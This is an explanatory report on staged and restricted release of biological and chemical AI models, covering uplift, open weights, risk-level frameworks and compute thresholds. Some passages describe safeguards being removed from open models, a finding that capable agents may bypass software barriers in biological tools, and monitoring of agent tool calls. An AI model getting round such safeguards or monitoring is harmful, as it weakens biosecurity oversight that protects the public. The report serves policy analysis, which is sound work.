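# Staged Release of Scientific AI Models with Hazardous Capabilities

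## What scientific AI models are and what staged release means

Staged release means making an AI model available to more users in steps, with checks between steps. A developer might give a new model first to a few partner laboratories, then to any organisation that passes a review, and eventually, if ever, to the general public. In the sciences, the practice concerns models with hazardous capabilities, which are good enough at biology, chemistry or a neighbouring field to help a malicious user. The same models can help a hospital or a drug company, so restricting access also limits beneficial uses.

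### Two kinds of scientific model

Most readers will know AI through general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Developers train these models on huge collections of text, code and other data, and users can type requests and get answers in ordinary language on nearly any subject. A specialised scientific model concentrates on one science, and the term covers two quite different kinds of system.

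One kind of scientific AI model learns from scientific data instead of prose. A biological AI model, for instance, learns from protein or genome sequences, which are strings of letters representing the building blocks of proteins and DNA. It learns which letters tend to occur together in nature, much as a language model learns which words do, and can then predict the effect of a mutation or propose a sequence that no organism carries. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) surveys what such models can do. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. ESM3 generated a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Evo 2 generates stretches of DNA a million letters long. Similar models in chemistry work with molecules.

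The user of such a model normally enters a sequence or a structure, and the model returns another sequence, a structure or a score. This exchange doesn't reveal what the user wants the result for, and Chan and colleagues point out that these models have no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request. Any refusal has to come from a safeguard built around the model, which developers usually haven't added. In a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI, 95% of the leading language models have documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the biological models that are not language models.

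The other kind of specialised model is a general-purpose large language model that the developer has tuned for a science and connected to scientific databases and software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind, a model of this kind for biology and drug discovery. Users write to it in plain language and get back literature reviews, data analyses and experimental plans. It can also decline a request, as any chatbot can.

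The two kinds also differ in size and cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A tuned scientific model starts from such a model or a cheaper one. Biological models vary widely. Evo 2 is very large for a biological model. Arcadia Science (2025), a research company, reports that it has 40 billion parameters (internal numbers set during training) and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. According to Epoch AI, training the largest protein language models takes about ten times as much computation as training more narrowly specialised biology models.

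Trying to rebuild a small tool costs very little. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild three biological tools. Over 72 attempts, the mean cost was about $21 in model fees and rented computing, and the averages ranged from about $2 to about $54 depending on the agent and the tool. These figures cover all attempts, whether or not the copy worked, and rebuilding a published tool is easier than inventing one. Still, the low cost suggests that money alone will not keep many people away from the smaller tools.

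Specialised tools and general-purpose models might differ in how much skill they require. Someone using a protein design model has to know which protein matters, run the software, interpret the scores and then test the results in the lab, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, AI-generated designs often fail to work. A general-purpose or tuned model takes much less skill to use at the computer. This difference is shrinking, because general-purpose agents can now operate the specialised tools for a user, and developers are adding chat interfaces to biological and chemical design software. There is little research on how much easier this makes the tools for a beginner. The categories also overlap, since Bengio and colleagues count a biological model as general-purpose if people can adapt it to a wide variety of tasks within biology.

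### Dual use and uplift

Knowledge or technology is dual-use when people can use it for good or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example of why it is hard to tell helpful from harmful uses of AI in biology. To develop the drug, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Live vaccines are another example, since their makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A developer who blocked every question about toxins would also block a good deal of medicine, but a person with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

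Developers try to estimate a model's uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means already available. The ability to discuss something dangerous is not enough to show uplift, because textbooks discuss it too. Anthropic describes significant uplift as giving a malicious user capabilities that the user could not find anywhere else. Researchers who run uplift studies use a looser standard. They test whether people who have an AI model do better than people who have, say, only the internet. A model that saved an expert six months of work would provide uplift by the looser standard but perhaps none by Anthropic's. The baseline also changes, because each capable model that becomes freely available reduces what the next one adds.

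How much uplift a model provides depends on the user's expertise. A novice may need help with nearly everything, including recognising wrong answers. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the replies. Experts from a neighbouring field can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

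It also depends on the task. Chan and colleagues report a randomised study of 153 people in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The review rightly warns against comparing such estimates directly, since pipetting and data analysis are different skills. Even so, the two results make it doubtful that a single number can describe how dangerous a model is.

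The distinction between novices and experts matters especially for scientific models. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, distinguishes the worry that chatbots might lower the skill a novice needs from the worry that biological tools might advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. It is still disputed whether AI mainly helps malicious experts or creates new ones.

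### Hosted access and open weights

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers used to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so what a developer can do after release depends mostly on who has them.

With hosted access, the parameters stay on computers that the developer or a host controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can log and screen those requests, limit their number, fix a fault for all users at once and close accounts. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because developers who publish the weights often keep the training code and data private.

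Many arrangements fall between these. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, programmable, downloadable and fully open. A developer can also restrict who may download a model, but Solaiman calls this an unreliable technical barrier because researchers share models with colleagues and nobody can monitor every copy. Weights can also leak before a planned release. In 2022, Stability AI began by offering hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked within 12 days.

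Bengio and colleagues explain why an open release cannot be taken back. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop some casual users, but people who have already downloaded the model keep it and can post it elsewhere. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Users can also remove the safeguards. Chan and colleagues say that open release makes every model-level safeguard they discuss unenforceable, because monitoring, screening outputs and withdrawing access all depend on the developer still controlling the system.

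A developer who starts with hosted access can publish the weights later, but cannot restrict access to them once they are published. This is the best reason to restrict access at first, though it does not settle how long to do so. Open weights let poorer laboratories build on work they could never afford to do themselves, let outsiders look for faults, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Most biological AI tools are open-weight.

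### From GPT-2 to the restricted releases of 2026

Staged release became well known through GPT-2, a text generator rather than a scientific model. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but withheld the full version, citing malicious uses, and released a much smaller one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's fears of fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI did not announce its plan to release the model in stages until May, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

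OpenAI used the intervals between releases to gather evidence. It shared the unreleased model with outside research groups under a legal agreement, watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked on software to detect machine-written text. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72. OpenAI thought this difference was small enough to favour releasing the largest version. The company also reported no strong evidence of misuse.

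GPT-2's staged release has some value as a precedent, but less than its fame suggests. It showed that a company could complete a staged release, but not that staging prevented harm, because hardly any misuse turned up at any stage and GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards. OpenAI also did not control the timetable alone, since by August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

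OpenAI also staged GPT-2's release in a way that few would now choose for a hazardous model. At each stage it put a larger model online for anyone to download, so it controlled the pace but could not withdraw a model once it was out. In most of the restricted releases of 2026, the company keeps the parameters and widens either the group of users or the range of permitted subjects. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to qualified business customers in the United States in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked and relaxed the block in August.

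GPT-Rosalind, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber were released in April 2026 to selected users only. The makers of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber were worried about the models' abilities in computer security. That month TIME ran an article entitled "'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal", which noted that the companies had imposed the limits voluntarily. In Nature's *Too dangerous to release*, Helen Toner of CSET expected the Mythos release to be the first of a series.

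Most of the public evidence on how developers handle scientific models comes from biology. Bengio and colleagues found that chemical risks had received less evaluation than biological ones, and that evaluators in both fields sometimes withhold their results as too sensitive. There is even less public evidence from nuclear science. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) describes how OpenAI gave specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks early access to GPT-4, a general-purpose model. A practice that works for protein models may not work in chemistry, and there is little published work to check this against.

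A developer deciding how to release a model first rates how dangerous it could be, then decides what to leave out of its training data, tests the result and chooses a form of release. It then vets the people who will have access, filters and monitors what they do, and widens or withdraws access as it learns more. The order is looser in practice, since a worrying test result can send the developer back to the training data. For an open-weight model, almost none of the steps after the choice of release apply.

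## Whether specialised models concentrate or spread dangerous capability

A developer can only stage the release of a model it controls. Companies can decide who gets a dangerous capability, and when, if it lies in a few large models on their own computers, but one careful developer makes little difference if the capability is spread across hundreds of small programs that anyone can download. As of 2026, biological AI models have mostly spread this way, while companies have kept control of the general-purpose models they tune for science. The two groups have become harder to treat separately because general-purpose models can now run the biological models and have begun to do some of the same work themselves.

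### Sandbrink's distinction

Much of the debate goes back to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) by Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford. Sandbrink argued that language models carry different risks from "biological design tools", which are biological AI models that help design proteins or other biological agents. One example is RFdiffusion, which generates protein shapes.

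On Sandbrink's account, language models mainly widen the group of people who can do what experts can already do. A search engine gives a beginner documents, while a language model can combine them, explain them at the right level and bring up a problem that the beginner didn't know to ask about. Sandbrink's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a PhD in virology but misunderstood some basic points and got stuck in the laboratory despite having the relevant protocols. Sandbrink thought an AI assistant might have helped with such difficulties, but accepted that the cult also failed for other reasons.

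A chatbot can do little to teach muscle memory, such as the feel of a pipette. It can help more with the small adjustments that experienced scientists make but rarely write down, and with problems that need knowledge from several fields. Sandbrink also expected AI agents and laboratory robots to reduce the need for large teams, which past weapons programmes had struggled to coordinate in secret.

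Design tools, by contrast, mainly help people who are already skilled. They raise the ceiling of harm, the worst that the most capable group could do. Sandbrink feared that such a group might design a pathogen more harmful than any natural one. States might also become more interested in biological weapons if AI made their effects more predictable, since unpredictability was one reason past governments held back from using them.

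Language models alone would let more people reach existing capabilities, and design tools alone would let experts do more. Together, they could give more people capabilities beyond those that exist now. Sandbrink expected the two technologies to converge through chat interfaces for design tools, AI assistants that help turn a design into a physical product, and perhaps eventually language models that design better than the specialised tools.

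Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative, and the evidence at the time was thin. In one exercise, students with no scientific training got worrying answers from chatbots within an hour, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. For specialised models, a 2022 study had shown that researchers could make a drug-discovery model generate toxic molecules. Sandbrink also pointed out that a design tool would help less skilled users too if its designs worked without laboratory testing, so the distinction between chatbots and specialised models was not absolute.

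The distinction is still useful for release decisions because it suggests which people a given control can affect. A company can screen the questions a beginner asks its chatbot, but it has far less influence over an expert who runs a design tool on a university computer.

### The case for spread

Biological tools are hard to restrict because there are so many of them. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Open publication was already common in 2023, when Sandbrink noted that companies did it as well as universities. In the *ReproBAIT* experiment, trying to rebuild a small published tool cost about $21 on average, so withholding a small tool may not keep it scarce for long.

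Bengio and colleagues cite two surveys that give a better indication of how many tools are dangerous than a simple count does. In one, researchers judged that 23% of the top-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In the other, only 3% of 375 tools, or about 11, had any safeguard.

Multiplying the percentages for the top-performing tools gives about 14%, so roughly one in seven was fully open and had, in the researchers' judgement, high potential for misuse. That is a substantial minority, but the underlying numbers may be small. The 61.5% figure could be eight tools out of 13, and if those 13 made up 23% of the sample, the whole sample was about 57 tools. In a sample this small, rating two or three tools differently would noticeably change the result. The ratings also concern potential misuse, so they do not show that anyone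 has misused the tools.

However, "fully open source" excludes tools whose developers published only the weights, so the share of high-risk tools that a determined person could obtain is probably higher than 61.5%.

The 3% figure is hard to interpret because many biological tools, such as those that classify samples or check data quality, don't need a safeguard. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced AI, concentrates instead on tools that help design, engineer or optimise something biological. The two surveys also covered different sets of tools, so nobody can combine them to find how many high-risk tools have a safeguard, which is the number a regulator would most want to know.

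Using these tools well also takes skill in both biology and computing. The Frontier Model Forum lists computing tasks that users often face, such as working from a command line, writing custom scripts and connecting several tools into one process. So for years anyone could download the models, but few people could get much out of them, which fits Sandbrink's view that design tools mostly made experts more capable.

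Controls on the model come too late for tools that are already public, though developers can still decide differently about the next one. Society can also add a check at the point where somebody tries to turn a digital design into physical material. Sandbrink thought mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would be particularly effective because it works whatever software the customer used. But the screening has to keep up with the design tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum, recent tests found that upgraded screening software could detect some AI-altered sequences of concern, which is encouraging but falls well short of guaranteeing detection.

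### The case for concentration

Only a few companies can afford to build the leading general-purpose models. Hosted access also lets a company offer a model to the public while withholding some of its capabilities, which the developer of a downloadable model cannot do. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6, a general-purpose model, to selected organisations in June 2026. OpenAI says it can make the model broadly available and still reserve the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted defenders.

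Developers have also kept some specialised models private. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had not released GPT-4b micro, a protein model it developed with the biotechnology startup Retro Biosciences, and had no clear timeline for turning it into a product. The model suggests changes to proteins that can turn ordinary cells into stem cells. Academic biologists have good reasons to publish their tools, since other scientists can then test and build on them, but a company with a commercial partner has good reasons to keep even a harmless model private.

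GPT-Rosalind, a general-purpose model that OpenAI tuned for biology and offers only to vetted organisations, is a better test of whether concentration reduces risk. Restricting it would matter most if it could do much more than the models everyone else can use. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.4, one of its mainline models, on LABBench2, which covers research tasks such as searching literature, querying databases and designing laboratory protocols. GPT-Rosalind did better on 6 of the 11 tasks. Its largest gain was on CloningQA, which tests planning the materials for molecular cloning, a standard way of copying pieces of DNA. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, GPT-Rosalind scored about 75% and GPT-5.4 about 73%.

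These differences are small, and the model did better on only 6 of the 11 tasks. OpenAI reported a more striking result from a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The test used unpublished RNA sequences so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. The best of the model's ten submissions beat more than 95% of past human expert scores at predicting what a sequence does, and ranked around the 84th percentile at generating sequences. But the test compared the model with 57 human scores rather than with GPT-5.4, so it doesn't show how much of the ability came from the tuning. Using the best of ten attempts also inflates the model's results somewhat.

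If the gap on dangerous tasks is as narrow as the gap on these benchmarks, restricting GPT-Rosalind achieves little by itself, because a malicious user whom OpenAI turned away could use the general-purpose model and lose only a little performance. Protection would then have to come mostly from that model's safeguards. OpenAI also made a free plug-in that connects its mainline models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, which gives ordinary users some of GPT-Rosalind's working environment.

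The gap could be wider on dangerous tasks. LABBench2 and BixBench measure ordinary research skills, and two models with similar scores could differ a good deal on some hazardous problem. They could also differ in what they refuse to do, which a benchmark of legitimate tasks would barely measure. Still, the published scores are no reason to treat a tuned model as a separate class of danger merely because its maker calls it specialised. OpenAI has a commercial reason to present its purpose-built model as a large advance, yet it reported only a modest advance over GPT-5.4.

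### General-purpose models that run specialised ones

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tested how well its models could design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. This work normally takes protein engineers weeks or months. Many medicines work by binding to a target this way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), a designer first chooses where on the target the new protein should attach. Specialised models then generate possible shapes, propose sequences that should fold into those shapes, and predict how each candidate would sit against the target. The designer improves the candidates over several rounds and sends the best to a laboratory.

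Claude did all of the designer's work. Anthropic gave two versions of Claude (Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8) long written instructions, internet access, and computing power to run publicly available specialist models. Its staff then approved access requests and kept the systems running, but gave no scientific advice. The laboratories Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 bound to their targets. Claude produced at least one working binder for 14 of the 15 targets.

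When the models worked on many targets at once, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's designs and 26.7% of Mythos Preview's bound to their targets. Mythos Preview's rate rose to 35.1% when it took one target at a time. Anthropic puts the typical rate in current design campaigns at 10% to 15%. Against a small protein called RBX1, Mythos Preview reached 40%, compared with 3.7% among the entrants to an earlier public competition. But none of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein had confirmed binding, and Mythos Preview failed on a difficult immune-system target for which the generally less capable Opus 4.8 found several binders.

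Protein designers disagreed that a general-purpose model had mastered their field. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argued that Claude got strong results by coordinating models that designers use every day, not by suddenly learning protein physics. For Horsman, the advance was that someone outside the field could now direct this work in ordinary language. Claus Wilke had wondered how Claude could do better than human experts with the same tools. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributed this to ESMFold2, a recent open model that Claude used to score its designs. Few designers had adopted it yet, but Anthropic had instructed Claude to use it.

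Wilke's explanation, which draws on an analysis by the protein designer Brandon Frenz, changes what can be concluded about uplift from the experiment. People gave Claude expert instructions of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), which Horsman describes as a guide to running a protein design campaign, covering which tools to use, when to use them and which scores to trust. Anthropic also didn't compare novices doing the task with and without Claude. The results therefore show that an agent with expert instructions can perform at an expert level, but not how far a beginner with a vague request would get. This is limited reassurance, though, because Anthropic has published the instructions and anyone can now use them.

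Money was another barrier. In the runs that covered many targets, each model could use up to 12,500 hours on an advanced AI chip, and Horsman guessed that the laboratory tests added over $100,000. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) puts the computing budget at up to $10,000 per target, more than most protein designers could spend. According to the same article, an internal general-purpose model then took just under four weeks to make more than 30 open biological models run about four times faster on average. It also cut the memory they need, so researchers can predict much larger structures on a single machine. If the speed-up applied to a whole design campaign, $10,000 of computing would fall to about $2,500. Anthropic released all the improved code.

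Here a model controlled by one company improved freely available models for everyone. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that protein design remained unavailable to general users of Claude Fable 5 because the skill is dual-use. The two decisions can be reconciled, since faster tools mostly help people who already know how to use them, while an agent supplies the missing know-how. Drug researchers with small budgets also stand to gain a lot from faster tools. But the decisions still work against each other, because one denies the public an agent for protein design while the other makes the tools faster for anyone who can run them.

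OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a model that can operate specialised biological tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tested a version of GPT-5.6 for OpenAI before its release, with the company's filters for biological risk switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model excelled at running protein design workflows and at reproducing published biological AI tools. If a paper describes a specialised model in enough detail for a good coding agent to reproduce it, withholding the weights may only delay people who have such an agent.

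Adaptyv, which runs one of the laboratories in Anthropic's experiment, describes the new arrangement as three layers. A general-purpose model interprets the goal and plans the work, specialist models make the designs and predictions, and an automated laboratory produces measurements. Companies are starting to sell the planning layer with connections built in. Anthropic's Claude Science, for example, is a research workbench with access to more than 60 scientific databases. This is much what Sandbrink expected of chat interfaces, except that the agent not only translates but also does the work that used to require an expert.

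### General-purpose models that design proteins themselves

OpenAI then tried to replace some of the specialised models. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes how its general-purpose GPT-6 models designed protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. In the first experiment, laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets.

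OpenAI's hit rate was lower than Anthropic's 35.1%. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site also known as Phoenix, gives 35 binders out of 322 designs, or 10.9%. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19% from 95 designs in 2023. OpenAI anticipated this comparison and pointed out that such rates depend heavily on how strictly a team filters its designs before testing and on what it counts as binding. That caveat is fair, and it applies equally to comparisons with Anthropic's rate.

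More importantly, GPT-6.2 designed only the three-dimensional shapes in this experiment. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates went to the laboratory. The Phoenix report concludes that OpenAI's claim to need no specialised model holds only for the first half of the process. In OpenAI's second experiment, its models rewrote the sequences of the binding loops of six nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. In a related test on fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 versions still bound. Changing a protein that already works is easier than inventing one, but these results suggest that general-purpose models can handle more than one stage of the work.

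The specialised models' advantage also seems to be shrinking. On MotifBench, a computer-based test in which a model must design a protein around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet checked the internal model's designs from this test in a laboratory, and OpenAI says its models still trail specialised ones at predicting complete protein structures.

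If general-purpose models overtake the specialised ones, the best design ability will move from open programs into models that a few companies host. That would concentrate the capability, because a company could refuse hazardous design requests or limit them to approved users. People could still use programs that are already available to download, such as RFdiffusion, so the companies would control only what newer models such as GPT-6 add. That control would last only until someone released a comparable general-purpose model with open weights.

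### Controls on the combined system

In a July 2026 brief focused mainly on agents that use biological tools, the Frontier Model Forum argues that the combination can create risks that neither would pose to the same degree alone. An agent might lower the barriers for beginners by choosing and running tools for them. It might also extend what experts can do by coordinating many tools and repeatedly improving a design. Sandbrink had assigned these two effects mainly to different technologies, but one system could now produce both.

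Much of this is a forecast, and the Forum calls its conclusions preliminary. It does cite some direct evidence. In 2026, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, found that language-model agents could already manage the early steps of selecting and operating several biological tools. Another RAND team studied software barriers inside the tools. The Forum concludes from this work that such barriers are unlikely to be enough, because a capable agent may bypass them.

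AI agents make built-in restrictions a less reliable way to keep a downloadable biological model safe. They also make it less reliable to restrict access to a single tool, because an agent might rebuild part of what the tool does from published papers and open software, or partly restore an ability that the tool's developers removed by filtering the training data. The Forum therefore recommends testing agents and tools together, since a protein model tested alone or a chatbot tested without tools might look harmless.

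A company that hosts an agent gains a new place to intervene, because when the agent runs a biological tool, the company can monitor its tool calls, code and data requests as well as the conversation. The Forum suggests that high-risk workflows could require additional authorisation, logging and human review. It also warns that monitoring designed for chatbots would miss a good deal, because the warning signs may be scattered over many steps. For example, the sequence of tools an agent uses in the day after a user asks for one protein structure might reveal much more than the request itself.

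These controls work only while a company runs the agent. When someone runs an open-weight agent with open biological tools on their own computers, no AI company sees the tool calls. The Forum acknowledges that its members cannot monitor the wider supply of biological tools. The only remaining checks are then at DNA suppliers and laboratories.

Different controls therefore affect different people. People who need an agent's help and have access only to a hosted one are the easiest to stop. An expert who can already run the open tools loses some speed and convenience if Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to help, but keeps the tools. Restricting new biological models can limit what that expert gains in future, if the models are restricted before publication and an agent cannot easily rebuild them. Because agents let more people use difficult software, a developer who judges a small protein model only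 by what its traditional users can do with it may underestimate the danger.

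## Deciding which models need restricted release

Most biological AI models need no special restrictions, and treating them all as dangerous would slow much ordinary research. A developer planning a staged release therefore starts by deciding how dangerous the model could be. For biological tools, policy researchers have proposed sorting models into levels and matching each level to a form of access. Companies that build general-purpose models instead name a few abilities in advance and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them.

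### The NTI risk levels

Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework sets out four risk levels. A tool's level depends mainly on its "misuse-relevant capabilities", meaning how far somebody could use it to cause harm. To help developers judge this, the framework lists misuse scenarios for eight categories of tool, including tools for protein engineering, predicting the properties of pathogens, and planning or automating experiments. The scenarios come from an index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

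New experimental data can also raise a tool's level, because a shortage of data limits many pathogen-related models. The ability to produce working designs very unlike anything in nature can raise it too, particularly if laboratory tests have confirmed that the designs work. A model that works across many kinds of organism may also need a higher level than one that works on a single virus.

The level then determines who may have access, with different rules for sharing the full model (code, training data and weights) and for offering hosted access.

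| Risk level | Published example | Who may receive the full model | Who may use hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Learns from diverse protein or genome sequences and works across many organisms, but has no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that can evade existing immunity, but is unlikely to work on other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
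| 4, high | Learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with validation from new experimental data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Above level 1, hosted access relaxes the requirement by one step, because the host keeps control of the model. At level 2, the licence should let recipients share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, it should forbid sharing.

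Level 2 is stricter than its name suggests. It covers the large, general protein and genome models that many laboratories now download anonymously. Under the framework, those laboratories would at least have to identify themselves. The upper limit of level 2 is also unclear. On a literal reading, ESM3's fluorescent protein is an experimentally validated novel design, which may justify a higher level for the model even though the protein is harmless. Carter and Butchello do not rate ESM3. Its developer offers hosted access to the model and openly releases only a smaller version.

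To develop the framework, Carter and Butchello first interviewed people involved in six cases where an organisation had managed access to a biological resource or considered doing so. They then interviewed 15 more people about the framework and circulated a full draft before an online workshop in September 2025. The interviews and feedback are good evidence of what developers would find workable. Interviewees thought, for example, that a simple registration process could reduce risk without burdening users much. The evidence that the levels are set correctly is much weaker, because nobody has tested whether tools at level 4 are more useful to an attacker than tools at level 2.

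The case studies also show why developers might want a scheme like this. Most of the organisations believed that their resources carried some biosecurity risk, but many had made that judgement ad hoc, with little guidance. A proper assessment would need people who understand how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, and few academic groups have them.

Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, doubted that managed access suited the tools of the time. Writing for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research organisation, Rivera argued that developers could not choose which tools to restrict until security experts told them which specific threats to guard against. Rivera also argued that managed access would cost too much for the academic groups that build most of these tools, and would hinder anyone trying to improve them. But Rivera expected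 that new tools might deserve stricter handling in the near to medium term.

The NTI framework partly answers this objection, because it leaves the lowest-risk tools unrestricted and gives developers a list of threats to consider. It does less to address the cost. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared hosting, but until funders do, a small laboratory with a level 4 model would have to run its own vetting scheme or keep the model private.

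### Taking two models through the levels

Suppose a university group has built a model that predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, using only public data. The model doesn't design anything, and the group finds no misuse scenario in which it would help much. It works on proteins from nearly any organism, which can raise a rating, but such features matter mainly when a tool already has some misuse-relevant capability, and this one has very little. The closest published example, a model that predicts protein interactions, is at level 1. The group can therefore release everything without restriction.

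A restricted model isn't necessarily dangerous. Google DeepMind, for example, lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3 but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users.

Suppose a vaccine laboratory builds a model to predict how changes in the genome of a high-risk virus affect the virus's behaviour. Pathogen property prediction is one of the eight categories with listed misuse scenarios, so the laboratory has reason to consider a higher level. Level 3 might be defensible if the model uses only public data and has not been experimentally validated. If the laboratory validates the model with its own new measurements of different variants, the model closely resembles the published example for level 4.

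At level 4, an outside scientist could get the weights only for a specific project that required them, and could not pass them on. To use the model through hosted access, the scientist would need only a good reason. Carter and Butchello say developers should accept peer review and reproducing a result as legitimate reasons whenever possible, so a journal's reviewers could still examine the model.

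The harmless predictor and the finished vaccine model were easy to rate. The vaccine model was harder to rate before validation because the framework has no scoring rule for adding up the features that raise a rating. Two careful groups could rate the same model at level 2 and level 3, and one would then vet people who wanted hosted access while the other let everyone in. Carter and Butchello present their guidance as a starting point rather than a prescription. For now, the levels depend heavily on who applies them.

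### Rating a model together with its tools

The structure predictor is rated low on the assumption that people will use it for its ordinary purpose. In Anthropic's protein design experiment, Claude scored its designs with ESMFold2, an open structure predictor, and Wilke credited much of Claude's success to that tool. A structure predictor can therefore be important to a system that designs proteins, even though it doesn't design them itself.

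That isn't a good reason to move structure predictors to level 4, because thousands of scientists use them for harmless work. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to test agents and tools together fits this case better. Carter and Butchello mention workflows that combine several tools, and one of their eight categories covers software that designs and runs experiments. But all four of their published examples are single models. For their user checks, they also assume that the tool works only on a computer, and they say that a tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

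*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) supports an even wider assessment. It describes a chain of steps from a malicious intention, through an idea and biological data, to a physical organism that somebody must grow and test. A model that excels at one step could add little danger if an attacker would still be stuck at the next. But a modestly capable model might supply the one step that an attacker could not otherwise manage, and the developer would then learn very little from its score on a general biology test.

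A developer can test one model in a few weeks but cannot rate every system that combines models, agents and databases, because there are too many combinations and new ones appear all the time. A practical compromise is to test a new biological model with the best agents available at the time and to repeat the rating when much better agents appear.

### Why computing power is a poor measure

Governments have sometimes preferred a simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers know this number before training starts, and it is harder to argue about than "misuse-relevant capability". A 2023 executive order from the Biden administration, since rescinded, required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

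A common rule of thumb shows how these thresholds would treat biological models:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so its training took roughly 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 22 times the biological threshold and a forty-fifth of the general one. A government using only the general threshold would have missed Evo 2, one of the largest biological models in existence.

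Even the lower threshold misses small models. By the same formula, training a hypothetical model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion letters of carefully chosen data would take 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The biological threshold is nearly 17,000 times higher. A single graphics card doing 40 trillion useful operations a second could finish the training in under two days. If the data concerned dangerous pathogens, this model might deserve level 4 even if Evo 2 does not.

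A threshold low enough to catch the small model would also catch a huge number of harmless ones, including student projects. Rivera points out that a computing threshold works only if ability keeps rising with training computation, and specialised models can be very capable with little of it. The measure is more useful for general-purpose models, since only a few developers can afford to train the leading ones. Even there, a government can use it only to decide which models to look at more closely.

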